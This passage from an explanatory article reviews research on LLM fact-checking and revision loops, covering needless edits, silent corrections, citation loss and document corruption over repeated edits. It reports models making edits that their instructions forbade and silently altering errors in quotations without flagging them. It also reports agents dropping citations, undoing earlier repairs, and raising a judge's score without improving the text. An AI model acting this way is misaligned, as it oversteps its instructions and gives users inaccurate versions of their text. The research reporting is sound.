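On PaLM's factual answers, removing the agreement model lowered preservation from 89.6 to 82.6, measured by the number of characters changed. Despite the extra edits, attribution rose by only 5.0 points instead of 9.3, probably because irrelevant excerpts overwrote text that other excerpts had supported. The pattern was the same for the dialogue replies, though the difference in attribution was small. On the reasoning tasks, attribution rose slightly more without the agreement model (9.1 points instead of 7.5), but preservation again fell by more than six points.

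The full RARR system also makes some needless edits, changing about one in ten factual answers that already had almost complete support. Even a justified edit can go too far. A passage about the song "It's My Party" credited only one of its four songwriters, and RARR correctly added the other three. In the same edit, it cut the description of Lesley Gore from "singer-songwriter, producer and arranger" to "singer", although the quoted evidence was only about who wrote the song.

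### Correcting a fact but not the reasoning

One of the reasoning tasks asks whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five. PaLM answered that Homer has five fingers and two hands, and therefore needs only one hand. RARR found an article saying that Homer and his family have only four fingers, so it changed the 5 to a 4 and changed nothing else. The revised passage says that Homer has four fingers and therefore needs only one hand to count to five.

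The conclusion is still wrong after the edit. The original was at least consistent, and anyone who knew how many fingers Homer has could have traced the error to its source. The revised version contradicts itself but scores better, because a source now supports its first sentence and only one character has changed, which gives a preservation score above 0.99. A full repair would also reverse the other two sentences. That would lower the score, and a strict rater might say it had changed the passage's intent, which would reduce combined preservation to zero. The measure therefore favors the partial repair. Gao and colleagues suggest another round of editing for logical coherence but didn't test one.

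Edits meant only to fix the language can also break an argument. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three commercial models revise 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. One student argued that since the perks didn't outweigh the cons, perhaps America wasn't ready for such cars. Claude Haiku, told to correct only grammar, reversed the premise by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready but dropped the "perhaps".

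Even the minimal edits changed the essays' meaning more than the students' own revisions did, as measured by a standard model of sentence meaning. The models also had an expert's feedback on each essay, some of it about content, which may have encouraged larger changes but doesn't explain why a grammar edit would reverse a premise.

### Editing text that has no errors

In *CLFEC*, Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models correct Chinese professional writing about current affairs, finance, law and medicine. They started with paragraphs that experts had verified, then added language errors to some, a single factual error to others, and both to a third group, and left the rest unchanged. The models had to return a list of corrections, and a correction counted only if it matched the reference exactly.

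The table shows results for GLM-4.7, a large Chinese model, when it searched for evidence and then corrected language and facts together. The last column is approximate because it is the number of edits multiplied by the share that were wrong.

| Errors in the paragraphs | Errors per 100 characters | Edits per 100 characters | Correct edits (%) | Wrong or needless edits per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
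| Language and facts | 0.72 | 0.72 | 72.1 | 0.20 |
| Language only | 0.47 | 0.64 | 64.2 | 0.23 |
| Facts only | 0.33 | 0.68 | 52.6 | 0.32 |
| None | 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |

Precision, the share of edits that are correct, would fall as errors became rarer even if the model's behavior stayed the same, for the same reason that most of a good checker's flags can be false alarms. But the last column shows that the behavior also changed. GLM-4.7 made more than twice as many bad edits per character on flawless text as on the text with the most errors. Kai and colleagues think that models asked to correct a text look for something to change and make edits based on taste when there are no real errors. The models often justified such edits by calling the new wording "more formal" or "more standard".

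The models did this despite instructions to change only clear errors, not to add or delete words just to make the text smoother, and to return an empty list if they found nothing wrong.

How the system organized the work made a large difference, as the next table shows for two of the models.

| Method | Edits per 100 characters of error-free text, DeepSeek-V3.2 | The same, GLM-4.7 | Correct edits on the whole test, DeepSeek-V3.2 (%) | The same, GLM-4.7 (%) |
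|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no search | 0.46 | 0.33 | 34.9 | 46.1 |
| Language first, then facts with search | 1.15 | 0.52 | 30.1 | 48.9 |
| Language and facts together, with search | 1.09 | 0.43 | 43.1 | 62.9 |
| Agent with a task list | 0.39 | 0.15 | 53.0 | 64.8 |

Correcting in two passes, first for language and then for facts, lowered both models' precision by 13 to 14 points compared with doing everything in one pass, and it found hardly any more errors. Kai and colleagues give two reasons. The second pass receives cleaner text, which leads to more edits based on taste, and the first pass may have rewritten the sentence that has to be located for a later factual correction. Because the two passes corrected different things, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeating a correction, though loops that run for many rounds have a related problem.

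The agent made the fewest needless edits. It first lists what to check and then works through the list. A simple program rejects any edit whose target doesn't appear exactly once in the text. In one case, two search results matched the original's figure of 136, but a third gave 123. The agent searched again, concluded that the third source was outdated, and left the correct figure alone. How well the method works depends on the model, however. With Qwen3-235B, the agent still made 0.87 edits per 100 characters of flawless text, only slightly fewer than the 0.96 it made in a single pass.

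Finished text usually resembles the test's error-free paragraphs more than the ones with errors. Before building the test, Kai and colleagues ran three commercial proofreading products on 2 million characters of published professional text. By hand, they confirmed about 4 errors per 10,000 characters for each product, excluding punctuation. GLM-4.7's agent makes about 15 edits per 10,000 characters of error-free text, the lowest rate in the table. The true error rate in published text must be higher than 4 per 10,000, since the products miss many errors, and unedited drafts contain more. Even so, running such an agent over text that an editor has already checked would probably produce more needless changes than repairs.

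A correct edit can also hide a deeper error. One medical paragraph gave the diagnosis as urethritis, with a typo, although the symptoms pointed to vaginitis. Models often fixed the typo but left the diagnosis unchanged. The typo might have made a human reader look twice at that sentence, and fixing it removed that cue.

### Correcting a source that should stay wrong

Some errors belong in the text. A summary of a student's essay should include the student's mistakes, and a quotation should keep the speaker's. If a politician claimed that unemployment was 3% when it was 5%, a reviser that changes the quotation to 5% misreports what the politician said.

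In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models correct errors that they should reproduce. They took 1,000 Wikipedia passages, replaced names and other specific terms with wrong ones, and told models either to summarize the text or to rephrase it "while preserving its meaning". They counted a harmful correction when the output contained the original term and not the altered one. In their example, a student's essay calls Confucius an American philosopher of the Civil War period. A model's summary instead describes him as a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, so a teacher who reads only the summary would think the student had got it right.

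In its summaries, GPT-4.1 restored 5.9% of the altered names and left out 82%, so it silently corrected about a third of the names it mentioned. The wrong names in that test came from adding random noise to a word's numerical representation and picking the nearest word, which can produce obvious errors. When a language model chose more plausible substitutes, GPT-4.1 restored 2.5% of all the altered names, or about 12% of those it mentioned.

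The rephrasing prompt comes closer to an instruction to be faithful, yet GPT-4o still restored 10.5% of the names altered with noise and 2.3% of those replaced with plausible substitutes. Neither prompt told the models to keep errors, so some users would welcome these corrections, but the problem is that the models made them without flagging them.

In some passages, the correct name may also still have appeared elsewhere, so the model could have restored it from the text. When Li and colleagues excluded names that occurred more than once, GPT-4o's rate for plausible substitutes in the first quarter of a passage fell from 4.4% to 1.7%.

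Larger models generally corrected more than smaller ones from the same family, presumably because they know more. All the models in the study are now old. Newer ones know more but may follow instructions better, so their correction rates could be higher or lower.

Models also make the opposite mistake of leaving errors uncorrected. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that eight models, including some frontier systems, failed to correct false statements in routine tasks at rates from 19% to 90%, even though their internal activity suggested that they had recognized the errors. Users are therefore safer saying whether they want errors corrected than relying on the model's default.

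### The arithmetic of revision

Whether revision helps overall depends on how often it repairs wrong answers, how often it breaks right ones, and how many of each there were at the start. The recovery rate $r$ is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right, and the harm rate $h$ is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. If $a$ is the initial accuracy, revision has a share $1-a$ of the answers to repair and a share $a$ to damage, so

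$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

The gains and losses cancel when $(1-a)\,r = a\,h$, which gives a break-even accuracy of

$$a^* = \frac{r}{r+h}$$

Revision raises accuracy if the writer starts below this level and lowers it if the writer starts above.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both rates for 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on three sets of questions. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, GSM8K has grade-school math problems, and Corr2Cause asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Each model answered, then received its own answer with an instruction to reconsider. The models had no search results or other outside evidence, so the study tested self-correction, not a full search and revision loop.

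The table shows six of the results, with break-even accuracy calculated from Zhang's counts.

| Model and task | Initial accuracy (%) | Recovery rate (%) | Harm rate (%) | Break-even accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 35.0 | 19.1 | 65 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5 | 48.1 | 4.2 | 92 | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2 | 26.5 | 3.4 | 89 | +7.3 |
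| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 40.1 | 3.3 | 92 | +11.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8 | 20.7 | 1.4 | 94 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 35.0 | 5.4 | 87 | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one started with 230 right answers and 1,089 wrong ones. Revision corrected 381 answers and spoiled 44, a large net gain even though it spoiled almost a fifth of the right answers. The larger model started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones. It spoiled a much smaller share of its right answers, but that still came to 159, more than the 122 it corrected, so its accuracy fell slightly. If it had spoiled right answers at the smaller model's rate, its accuracy would have fallen by about 13 points.

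The smaller model's gain may reflect poor first answers more than an ability to correct them. Its starting score of 17% is very low for grade-school math, and even Qwen2.5-72B started at only 41% in the same study. Some models may have had too little room to write out their working the first time. If so, the second attempt was partly their first chance to work through the problem properly. Zhang also scores answers as wrong if the program can't extract them, so formatting problems affect both rates.

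Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. Accuracy fell most often on BoolQ, in 20 of 28 cases, probably because most models already answered more than 80% of its questions correctly.

Zhang's rates don't apply to a reviser that searches. Good pages should raise the recovery rate, and misleading ones can raise the harm rate, as they did in ClashEval. The formula still holds and can be extended to include the checker. If the reviser changes only what the checker flags, the recovery rate is the share of errors the checker catches times the share of those the reviser repairs. The harm rate is the false alarm rate times the share of wrongly flagged claims that the reviser makes false.

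In the earlier base-rate example, the checker flagged 18 of 20 wrong claims and 49 of 980 right ones. If a reviser then edits all 67 flagged claims, correcting 80% of the wrong ones and introducing errors into half of the right ones (both rates are made up), it fixes about 14 claims and spoils about 25.

The formula also gives repairs and new errors equal weight. In the table, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model repaired 130 answers on GSM8K and broke 44, for a gain of 6.5 points. If one new error does three times as much harm as one repair does good, the 44 broken answers outweigh the 130 repaired ones. A weight of three is plausible for a loop that attaches a citation to the new error. Zhang includes such a weight in the theory but tests only equal weights.

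### Limiting how much the reviser changes

RARR limits the size of each edit, which stops wholesale rewriting but does nothing to make the edit accurate. The changes from ocean currents to ballast water and from five fingers to four are both far below that limit.

Asking the model to make small edits works better than one might expect, at least for code. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put small bugs into 400 short programs, so that they knew the smallest possible repair. One bug needed a single changed line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, and both versions passed the same tests. To measure this, the researchers compared the size of the model's edit with the size of the known repair:

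$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

Here $C$ is the program with the bug, $M$ the model's version and $G$ the correct version. The distance $d$ is the number of words and symbols that differ, as a share of those in the longer program. An $E$ above zero means the model changed more than it needed to.

Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the prompt lowered the average $E$ from 0.195 to 0.131. It also raised the share of programs that passed their tests by 2.3 points, so the models made smaller edits without repairing fewer programs. The models that had edited most heavily improved most. GPT-5.5 nearly halved its excess, while Claude Opus 4.7, which had little to begin with, hardly changed. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, reduced the excess to 0.050 on kinds of bugs the model hadn't seen in training.

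Code has tests that show whether a repair worked, and each of these programs had a real bug, so the experiment can't show how the instruction affects text with nothing to repair. The results of *CLFEC*, whose prompts contained similar instructions, are less encouraging on that question. In *Harmful Factuality*, telling models to use only knowledge from the given text roughly halved the number of harmful corrections. That instruction suits summarization but would defeat the purpose of fact-checking.

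In larger software projects, coding agents add unneeded code in their first attempt at a fix as well as when they revise it. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that 20% of the code in the first fix was unneeded, compared with 26% of the code added during revision. These figures leave out Google's Gemini Flash models.

Researchers in grammar correction have worked on overcorrection since they first tried ChatGPT on the task in 2023. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) describes how their remedies progressed from simple instructions to separate steps for finding and fixing errors. Its own prompts list the types of error the model may correct.

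Choosing prompt examples to suit the text can also help. In *Encode Errors* (2026), this cut false corrections in a Romanian collection from 1,603 to 1,153, while the model found about as many real errors as before. In Estonian, precision rose from 6.7% to 9.0%, but the share of errors found fell from 20.3% to 14.2%.

*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) has the same model correct a text several times and keeps only the edits that most versions share. This should remove needless edits that appear in only a few versions, but not those the model makes every time, and it multiplies the compute needed.

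### Letting the reviser change nothing

Zhang compared five instructions for reconsidering an answer, using 11 models and the same initial answers to BoolQ questions. Some instructions encouraged the model to keep its answer, and others encouraged it to change the answer if the earlier reasoning had any plausible weakness. All five lowered average accuracy. Accuracy fell least with a neutral instruction to double-check the answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Instructions that encouraged change more strongly made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

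Allowing a model to change nothing can also make the second pass useless. In one math run, OLMo-3-7B was instructed to keep the previous answer unless it could identify a concrete contradiction. It had 533 correct answers before the revision and the same 533 afterwards. The model explicitly kept 869 answers, and the system kept another 432 by default. The second pass used a full round of generation and fixed nothing, although more than half of the answers were wrong.

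An instruction to preserve the text mainly raises the reviser's threshold for making changes. Unless the model can distinguish wrong answers from correct ones, it will damage fewer correct answers but also fix fewer wrong ones. A checker faces the same trade-off between false alarms and misses.

### Choosing when to revise

A more selective approach is to revise an answer only when revision is likely to help. Zhang trained small statistical models, called gates, to predict this from signals available after the first answer, such as how confident the language model was and whether the answer had the right format. The system revises the answer if the gate predicts a benefit, and otherwise keeps the first answer and saves the extra computation.

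The gate helped most for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ. Revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only when the gate allowed it raised accuracy to 86.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B on math problems, the gate made almost no difference. Accuracy was 43.0% when every answer was revised and 43.6% with the gate, so nearly all of the gain came from revision.

In other cases, the gate did much worse than always revising. Always revising raised Qwen3-Coder-30B from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause, while the gate left it at 56.1%. On the same task, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached 77.8% with always revising and only 71.3% with the gate. Always revising beat the gate in 20 of the 78 combinations that have a gate result, though usually by less than half a point.

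Zhang also had the system pick one policy for each model and task: always keep the first answer, always revise, or use the gate. In 10 of the 82 combinations, the chosen policy was still less accurate than keeping every first answer, which would also have taken less computation.

Zhang calls the results for the gates and policy choice exploratory. The surviving records don't link every result to a saved version of the gate or show that the test questions were separate from those used to tune it. If they overlapped, the gains would look larger than they are. The study also leaves out the leading commercial models and didn't test whether a gate trained for one model or task works for another. Training a gate requires questions with known answers. BoolQ and GSM8K each have more than 7,000 available for training, but few people who want to check a report or a set of articles have anything comparable.

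## What happens when the loop repeats

A system that checks a text once can check it again, and some, such as FactCorrector, are designed to. A second round might catch errors that the first one missed, but it starts from text that the reviser partly wrote, and nothing distinguishes the reviser's mistakes from the rest of the text. If the reviser replaced a true date with a false one and attached a citation, the next round starts with a false claim that has a source. Unless the system keeps a separate record, nothing shows which sentences the checker has already passed, so the reviser may still change them.

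If the first round raised accuracy, the second also has fewer wrong claims to fix and more correct ones that it could make wrong. If the harm and recovery rates stayed constant, accuracy would move towards the break-even level described earlier and stay there. But the recovery rate probably falls, because the errors that survive a round tend to be the hardest for the checker.

Errors can also survive many steps even when the system has evidence against them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents worked together on a task. The original mistake usually came early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. A problem was flagged in 31% of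 the runs, but none of the responses removed the error. That last result partly reflects the sample, because the study covered only failed runs and so left out most cases in which an agent repaired its mistake. The tasks also weren't text revisions, and a language model did the labeling.

### Asking an agent to revise its report

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested revision directly in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, using a benchmark called MR DRE. Five deep research agents wrote and then revised reports on 266 questions. Each question came with an expert's list of points that a good report should cover, and GPT-4.1-mini scored each point as covered, partly covered or absent.

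The agents received one of three kinds of feedback. Content feedback was a request for one point that the judge had marked as missing or incomplete. Format feedback was a request for a change in presentation, such as a glossary or more subheadings. The third kind was only the sentence "Please reflect on your current report and revise it."

The agents were good at doing what the feedback asked. They made more than 90% of the requested changes in nine of the ten combinations of agent and specific feedback, and 85.5% in the tenth. To measure what else changed, Chen and colleagues defined a break rate. With $s_{i,t}$ for the score of point $c_i$ in version $t$ of the report, it is

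$$\text{break rate} = \frac{|\{c_i : s_{i,t-1} > 0 \ \text{and}\ s_{i,t} < s_{i,t-1}\}|}{|\{c_i : s_{i,t-1} > 0\}|}$$

The break rate is the share of points at least partly covered in the previous version that score lower after the revision. If the previous version covered 12 points and three of them now score lower, the break rate is 25%. A point counts as broken whether the revision deletes it or it drops from full to partial coverage.

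| Agent | Reflect (%) | Format (%) | Content (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 11.4 | 14.0 | 23.5 | 16.3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 14.9 | 14.8 | 29.7 | 19.8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 9.9 | 23.2 | 31.5 | 21.5 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 8.5 | 23.9 | 38.6 | 23.7 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 20.5 | 27.8 | 34.3 | 27.5 |

Chen and colleagues report that agents damage 16–28% of previously covered content, which matches the range of the averages in the last column. The averages combine three kinds of feedback, and the damage differed greatly between them. Every agent did the most damage after content feedback, the kind closest to a checker's flag.

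A report can therefore get worse even when an agent does exactly what the user asked. Suppose a report covers 12 of 20 points and the feedback names one of the missing ones. The agent will almost certainly add it, but at the average break rate for content feedback, about 32%, it will also damage nearly four of the 12 points already covered. Four of the five agents lost coverage on all three collections of questions, by as much as 11.5 percentage points. Coverage stayed roughly the same for DR Tulu, which had the lowest break rate.

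Judging errors explain little of this. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 points that the judge had counted as broken and agreed with about 96% of its scores from before and after the revision.

One example is a report on the software company Palantir. The feedback asked for more varied sentence lengths, which shouldn't affect the content. The original passage described Foundry, Palantir's product for commercial clients, and said the company had gone public through a direct listing, though it also used the term IPO. The rewritten passage is livelier, but it omits Foundry and the direct listing and keeps only the inaccurate term "IPO", which refers to a different way of going public.

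A fact-checking loop might do less damage than this, because correcting a date requires a smaller edit than adding a missing topic. But it might also do more, because some of a checker's flags are false alarms, while the content feedback in MR DRE always named something the judge had found lacking.

### Telling an agent to reflect

The instruction to reflect produced the lowest break rates for four of the five agents. But the break rate doesn't cover citations, so Chen and colleagues also measured citation faithfulness, the share of cited claims that the cited source supports. Perplexity's agent scored between 72% and 76% on the three collections before reflecting, and 56, 61 and 67 points lower afterward.

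Most of that fall came from citations disappearing. In 68% of cases, the agent returned a report with no citations. The average report had about 126 cited claims before reflection, 96 of them supported, and about 25 afterwards, 9 of them supported. The remaining citations were also less reliable, as the supported share of cited claims fell from roughly 77% to 38%.

The other three agents that cite sources lost much less, between 2 and 10 points. (Tongyi's agent doesn't produce citations.) LangChain's agent was the only one whose coverage clearly improved after reflection, by 3 to 4 points, and it did so by writing more. The average report gained about 11 claims, but the number supported by a citation rose by fewer than two, so most of the new material only gives readers more to check.

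### Further rounds and attempted remedies

Chen and colleagues then extended the test to four versions of each report, on a smaller set of 75 questions. Before each revision, the agent received new content feedback, and the earlier drafts and feedback stayed in its input. They compared the results with an ideal agent that made every requested change without damaging anything else. By the fourth version, OpenAI's agent was 9% behind this ideal and Perplexity's was 26% behind. Some agents improved gradually, but Tongyi's and Perplexity's barely improved or got worse. Citation faithfulness declined over the rounds for every agent that cites sources.

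The agents also undid their own repairs. After its first revision, Perplexity's agent had satisfied 90% of the feedback. By the fourth version, it satisfied only 66% of all the feedback up to that point, although it still carried out about nine in ten of the latest requests. The earlier feedback was still in its input, but that evidently wasn't enough to preserve the changes.

When the feedback named more missing points at once, coverage rose more and the break rate fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents' edits are less disruptive when they have more to fix. A checker should therefore probably collect all its flags and send them to the reviser together, as FactCorrector does, instead of starting a new revision for each one.

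Two remedies reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the feedback into a step-by-step edit plan, with an instruction to make only those edits. In the second, a separate model, Qwen3-30B, did the revising and could search the web up to ten times. With content feedback, the plan reduced the break rate from 29.6% to 16.1% for OpenAI's agent and from 25.6% to 14.1% for DR Tulu. The separate reviser reduced it to 10.7% and 9.5%, respectively. Neither remedy made much difference with format feedback, and neither stopped the loss of citation quality in the OpenAI agent's reports.

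The agents in these tests used models from 2025, and the most expensive models cost too much to test. In a trial on ten questions, OpenAI's stronger o3 agent had a break rate of 19.1% with content feedback. This suggests that a better model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, though ten questions are too few to establish much.

### Twenty edits to one document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) describes a test with many more rounds, in which 19 models edited real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and fiction. Edited documents are hard to judge, so the benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses only edits that the model can reverse. For example, the model splits an organization's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would reproduce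 the original document, so any difference in content is damage.

Each relay consists of ten consecutive round trips, or 20 edits, and each edit runs in a new session with no memory of the previous ones. A separate program for each field compares the result with the original. For recipes, the program ignores a change from 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg but penalizes a change to 800 g.

After 20 edits, the 19 models had lost an average of half the content. The best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost about 25%. Results varied greatly by field, and most models preserved Python code almost perfectly. The researchers' standard for reliable delegation was a score of at least 98%, which even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached in only 11 of the 52 fields.

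### Why a short test misleads

A model's score after one round trip is a poor guide to its score after ten. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after one round trip (two edits), but 48.3 and 64.1 after ten (twenty edits). GPT-5 finished slightly behind the older GPT-4.1, which had scored almost three points lower than GPT-5 after the first round trip.

The obvious way to predict the result of many round trips from a short test is to assume that each one loses the same share of the remaining content. A model that keeps a share $q$ after the first round trip should then keep $q^{10}$ after ten. The table compares this prediction with the measured scores.

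| Model | Score after 2 edits | Predicted after 20 | Measured after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72.2 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55.0 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 55.6 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39.4 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 30.8 | 49.5 |

Every model lost less content than it would have if each round trip had removed the same share as the first. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% of the content in the first round trip, but less than 1% of what remained in the last. One reason is that most documents came with fewer than ten different tasks, so some tasks repeated. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 after repeating a single task ten times and 66.9 after a mixture of tasks. New kinds of edits therefore caused most of the loss, and final scores would probably have been lower if no task had repeated.

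Averaging over documents that degrade at different rates has a similar effect. Suppose half the documents stay intact and the other half lose 11.4% in each round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3, the same as GPT-5.4's, but after ten it is 65, well above the 55.6 that a constant 5.7% loss per round trip would give. The average falls more slowly in later rounds because the documents that degrade have already lost much of their content.

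Within a single document, the losses also come mostly in large drops. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if the score fell by at least ten points, and these failures accounted for more than 80% of the total loss for every model. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's relays and 55% of GPT-5.4's had at least one critical failure. A loop can therefore seem safe for several rounds and then damage much of the text in one, so a reviewer who checks only the first round could easily see nothing wrong.

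Scores were lower when documents were longer or the input included irrelevant files. In a smaller test with documents from five fields, GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. In the main test, the model also received unneeded files on related topics. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8, though the difference after two edits was less than half a point. A search and revision loop is likely to have similar clutter in its input, because many of the pages it retrieves are irrelevant.

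### What DELEGATE-52 leaves open about fact-checking

The 25% figure isn't an estimate of how much a fact-checking loop would damage a text, because the tasks in DELEGATE-52 often reorganize a whole document, whereas a factual correction may change two words. In a separate analysis of single round trips, tasks that required splitting, merging or classifying tended to be harder for GPT-5.2 than local changes to strings of text, although the correlations were weak.

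The design also can't measure whether a model improves a document, only how well it preserves one over many edits. A reviser needs to do both. The original document serves as the correct answer, so the best a model can do is leave it as it was. A real correction removes an error for good, and reversing it would put the error back. The test also doesn't require a model to search for evidence or reach a verdict.

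In May 2026, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* called the benchmark a stress test and said that commercial products can reduce such losses with verification loops, specialized tools and human oversight. The caution is fair because the paper's agent setup was basic. Giving four GPT models tools for editing files and running code lowered their final scores by 6 points on average, but a system designed for the task might do better. However, the note gives no measurements of how much these safeguards help.

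Newer models will probably score higher. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o finished with 14.7, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, finished with 71.5. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but there seem to be no published DELEGATE-52 results for them yet, so the losses in the table are best read as those of good models in early 2026.

### When the score rises but the text doesn't improve

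A loop that continues until the checker's score stops rising uses the checker both to guide the edits and to judge them. This can go wrong even if the reviser makes no mistakes. In the earlier example, 20 of a text's 100 claims are wrong and the checker misses 30% of the errors. If it misses the same six every time, the reviser can fix the other 14 and get a perfect score, and further rounds won't find the six that remain.

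The checker's random errors cause a different problem. Suppose the loop produces several versions and keeps the one with the highest score. That version will tend to be better than the others, but the checker will also tend to have overrated it. In a simple model, where real quality and the checker's error vary independently and both follow a bell curve,

$$\frac{\text{expected gain in quality}}{\text{gain in score}} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

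Here $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance in quality between versions and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the checker's errors. If the two are equal, half of the gain in score reflects a real improvement in quality. Later versions usually differ less in quality, while the checker's errors stay just as large. The real share of each gain therefore shrinks, and the score can keep rising after the text has stopped improving. Developers who tune a system against the same judge for many versions face a similar risk.

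There is little direct evidence from fact-checking loops, but MR DRE tested a fairly similar setup. Its content feedback listed items that the judge had marked as missing, and the same judge then scored the revised report against the same list. When the separate reviser applied the feedback for OpenAI's agent, coverage rose by 5.1 points but citation faithfulness fell by 30.4. For DR Tulu, coverage rose by 5.8 points and faithfulness fell by 8.4. In a loop that tracked only coverage, both results would count as improvements.

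This doesn't prove that pursuing the coverage score caused the loss of citations. Without the separate reviser, OpenAI's agent had already lost 22.2 points of faithfulness, and its coverage fell as well. But Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Perplexity's reports. After the instruction to reflect, the reports' presentation scores rose by 2.5 to 6 points while most of their citations disappeared. Any single score can miss this kind of damage if it measures something else.

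### When to stop

Neither MR DRE nor DELEGATE-52 compares ways of ending the loop, so the case for each method rests on arithmetic and on how errors behaved in those tests. The simplest method is to fix the number of rounds in advance. This limits both the cost and the number of chances to do damage, but the right number depends on the text. For a mostly correct text, one round with all the flags together is probably a better default than three, because the agents in MR DRE often undid earlier changes.

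If the loop stops only when the checker raises no flags, false alarms can keep it running. Suppose all 100 claims in a text are correct and the checker has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one. The chance of a round without flags is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. With a 1% false alarm rate, it is still only about 37%. The loop would keep sending correct claims to the reviser, and each unnecessary edit could introduce an error.

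If the checker raises the same false alarms every time, the system can ignore repeats and stop when there are no new flags. This avoids endless rounds, but the lack of new flags is then only weak evidence that the text is correct, because the checker is repeating its earlier verdicts. Running the same checker again helps most when its misses are random. If each check independently missed 30% of errors, three checks would together miss less than 3%. But if false alarms were also random, at 10% per check, the three checks would flag 27% of correct claims at least once.

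Locking the passages that have passed addresses the damage in MR DRE more directly. The software has to enforce the lock by accepting edits only to flagged sentences and copying everything else unchanged. In MR DRE, agents were instructed in the edit plan to avoid wider rewriting, and OpenAI's agent still broke 16% of the covered points. A lock also preserves errors that the checker missed, and it can leave a text inconsistent. In the passage about Homer Simpson's fingers, a lock on every sentence except the first would have guaranteed the contradiction that RARR produced. The system therefore has to recognize sentences that depend on a corrected fact and unlock them.

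The last option is to compare each new version with the first draft as well as the previous version. RARR rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters, but ten permitted edits could still change 500. A comparison with the first draft would reveal that drift. Because the loop is supposed to fix errors in the first draft, the comparison should pick out only the changes that no flag accounts for. Some of this comparison needs no language model. A program that counts citations would have caught most of the damage to Perplexity's reports.

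Changes in meaning are harder to detect. For the two Claude models in DELEGATE-52, only about a quarter of the loss came from missing content. The rest came from content that was still there but wrong, which a drop in length wouldn't reveal. Laban and colleagues also tried GPT-5.4 as a judge of how well an edited document preserved the original. On documents of similar length, its ratings correlated at only 0.47 with those of the specialized programs, and language model judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly. If the loop detects a bad round, it can go back to the last good version, provided it has kept one.

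## Checkers that share the writer's mistakes

In Microsoft's Critique, one company's model reviews a report that another company's model drafted. Many business users also put the same question to two chatbots. Both practices rely on the second model making different mistakes from the first. If it tends to be wrong about the same things, it will approve many of the errors it should catch, and a reader may take the agreement as confirmation.

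### Why models go wrong together

AI companies train their models largely on the same public text, so a false statement that appears on many web pages can reach all the models. The companies also use similar methods to turn a trained model into an assistant. Some train new models on the output of older ones (distillation), which can pass on the older models' errors. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues that links these three causes to similar behavior across model families. In the audit, the more closely a judge was linked to the writer, the more it tended to approve too much.

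Shared web pages, discussed earlier, are a fourth cause, and they can mislead both models however different their training was.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose one checker misses a share $p$ of the errors in a text and another misses a share $q$. The share that both miss is

$$p\,q + \varphi\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

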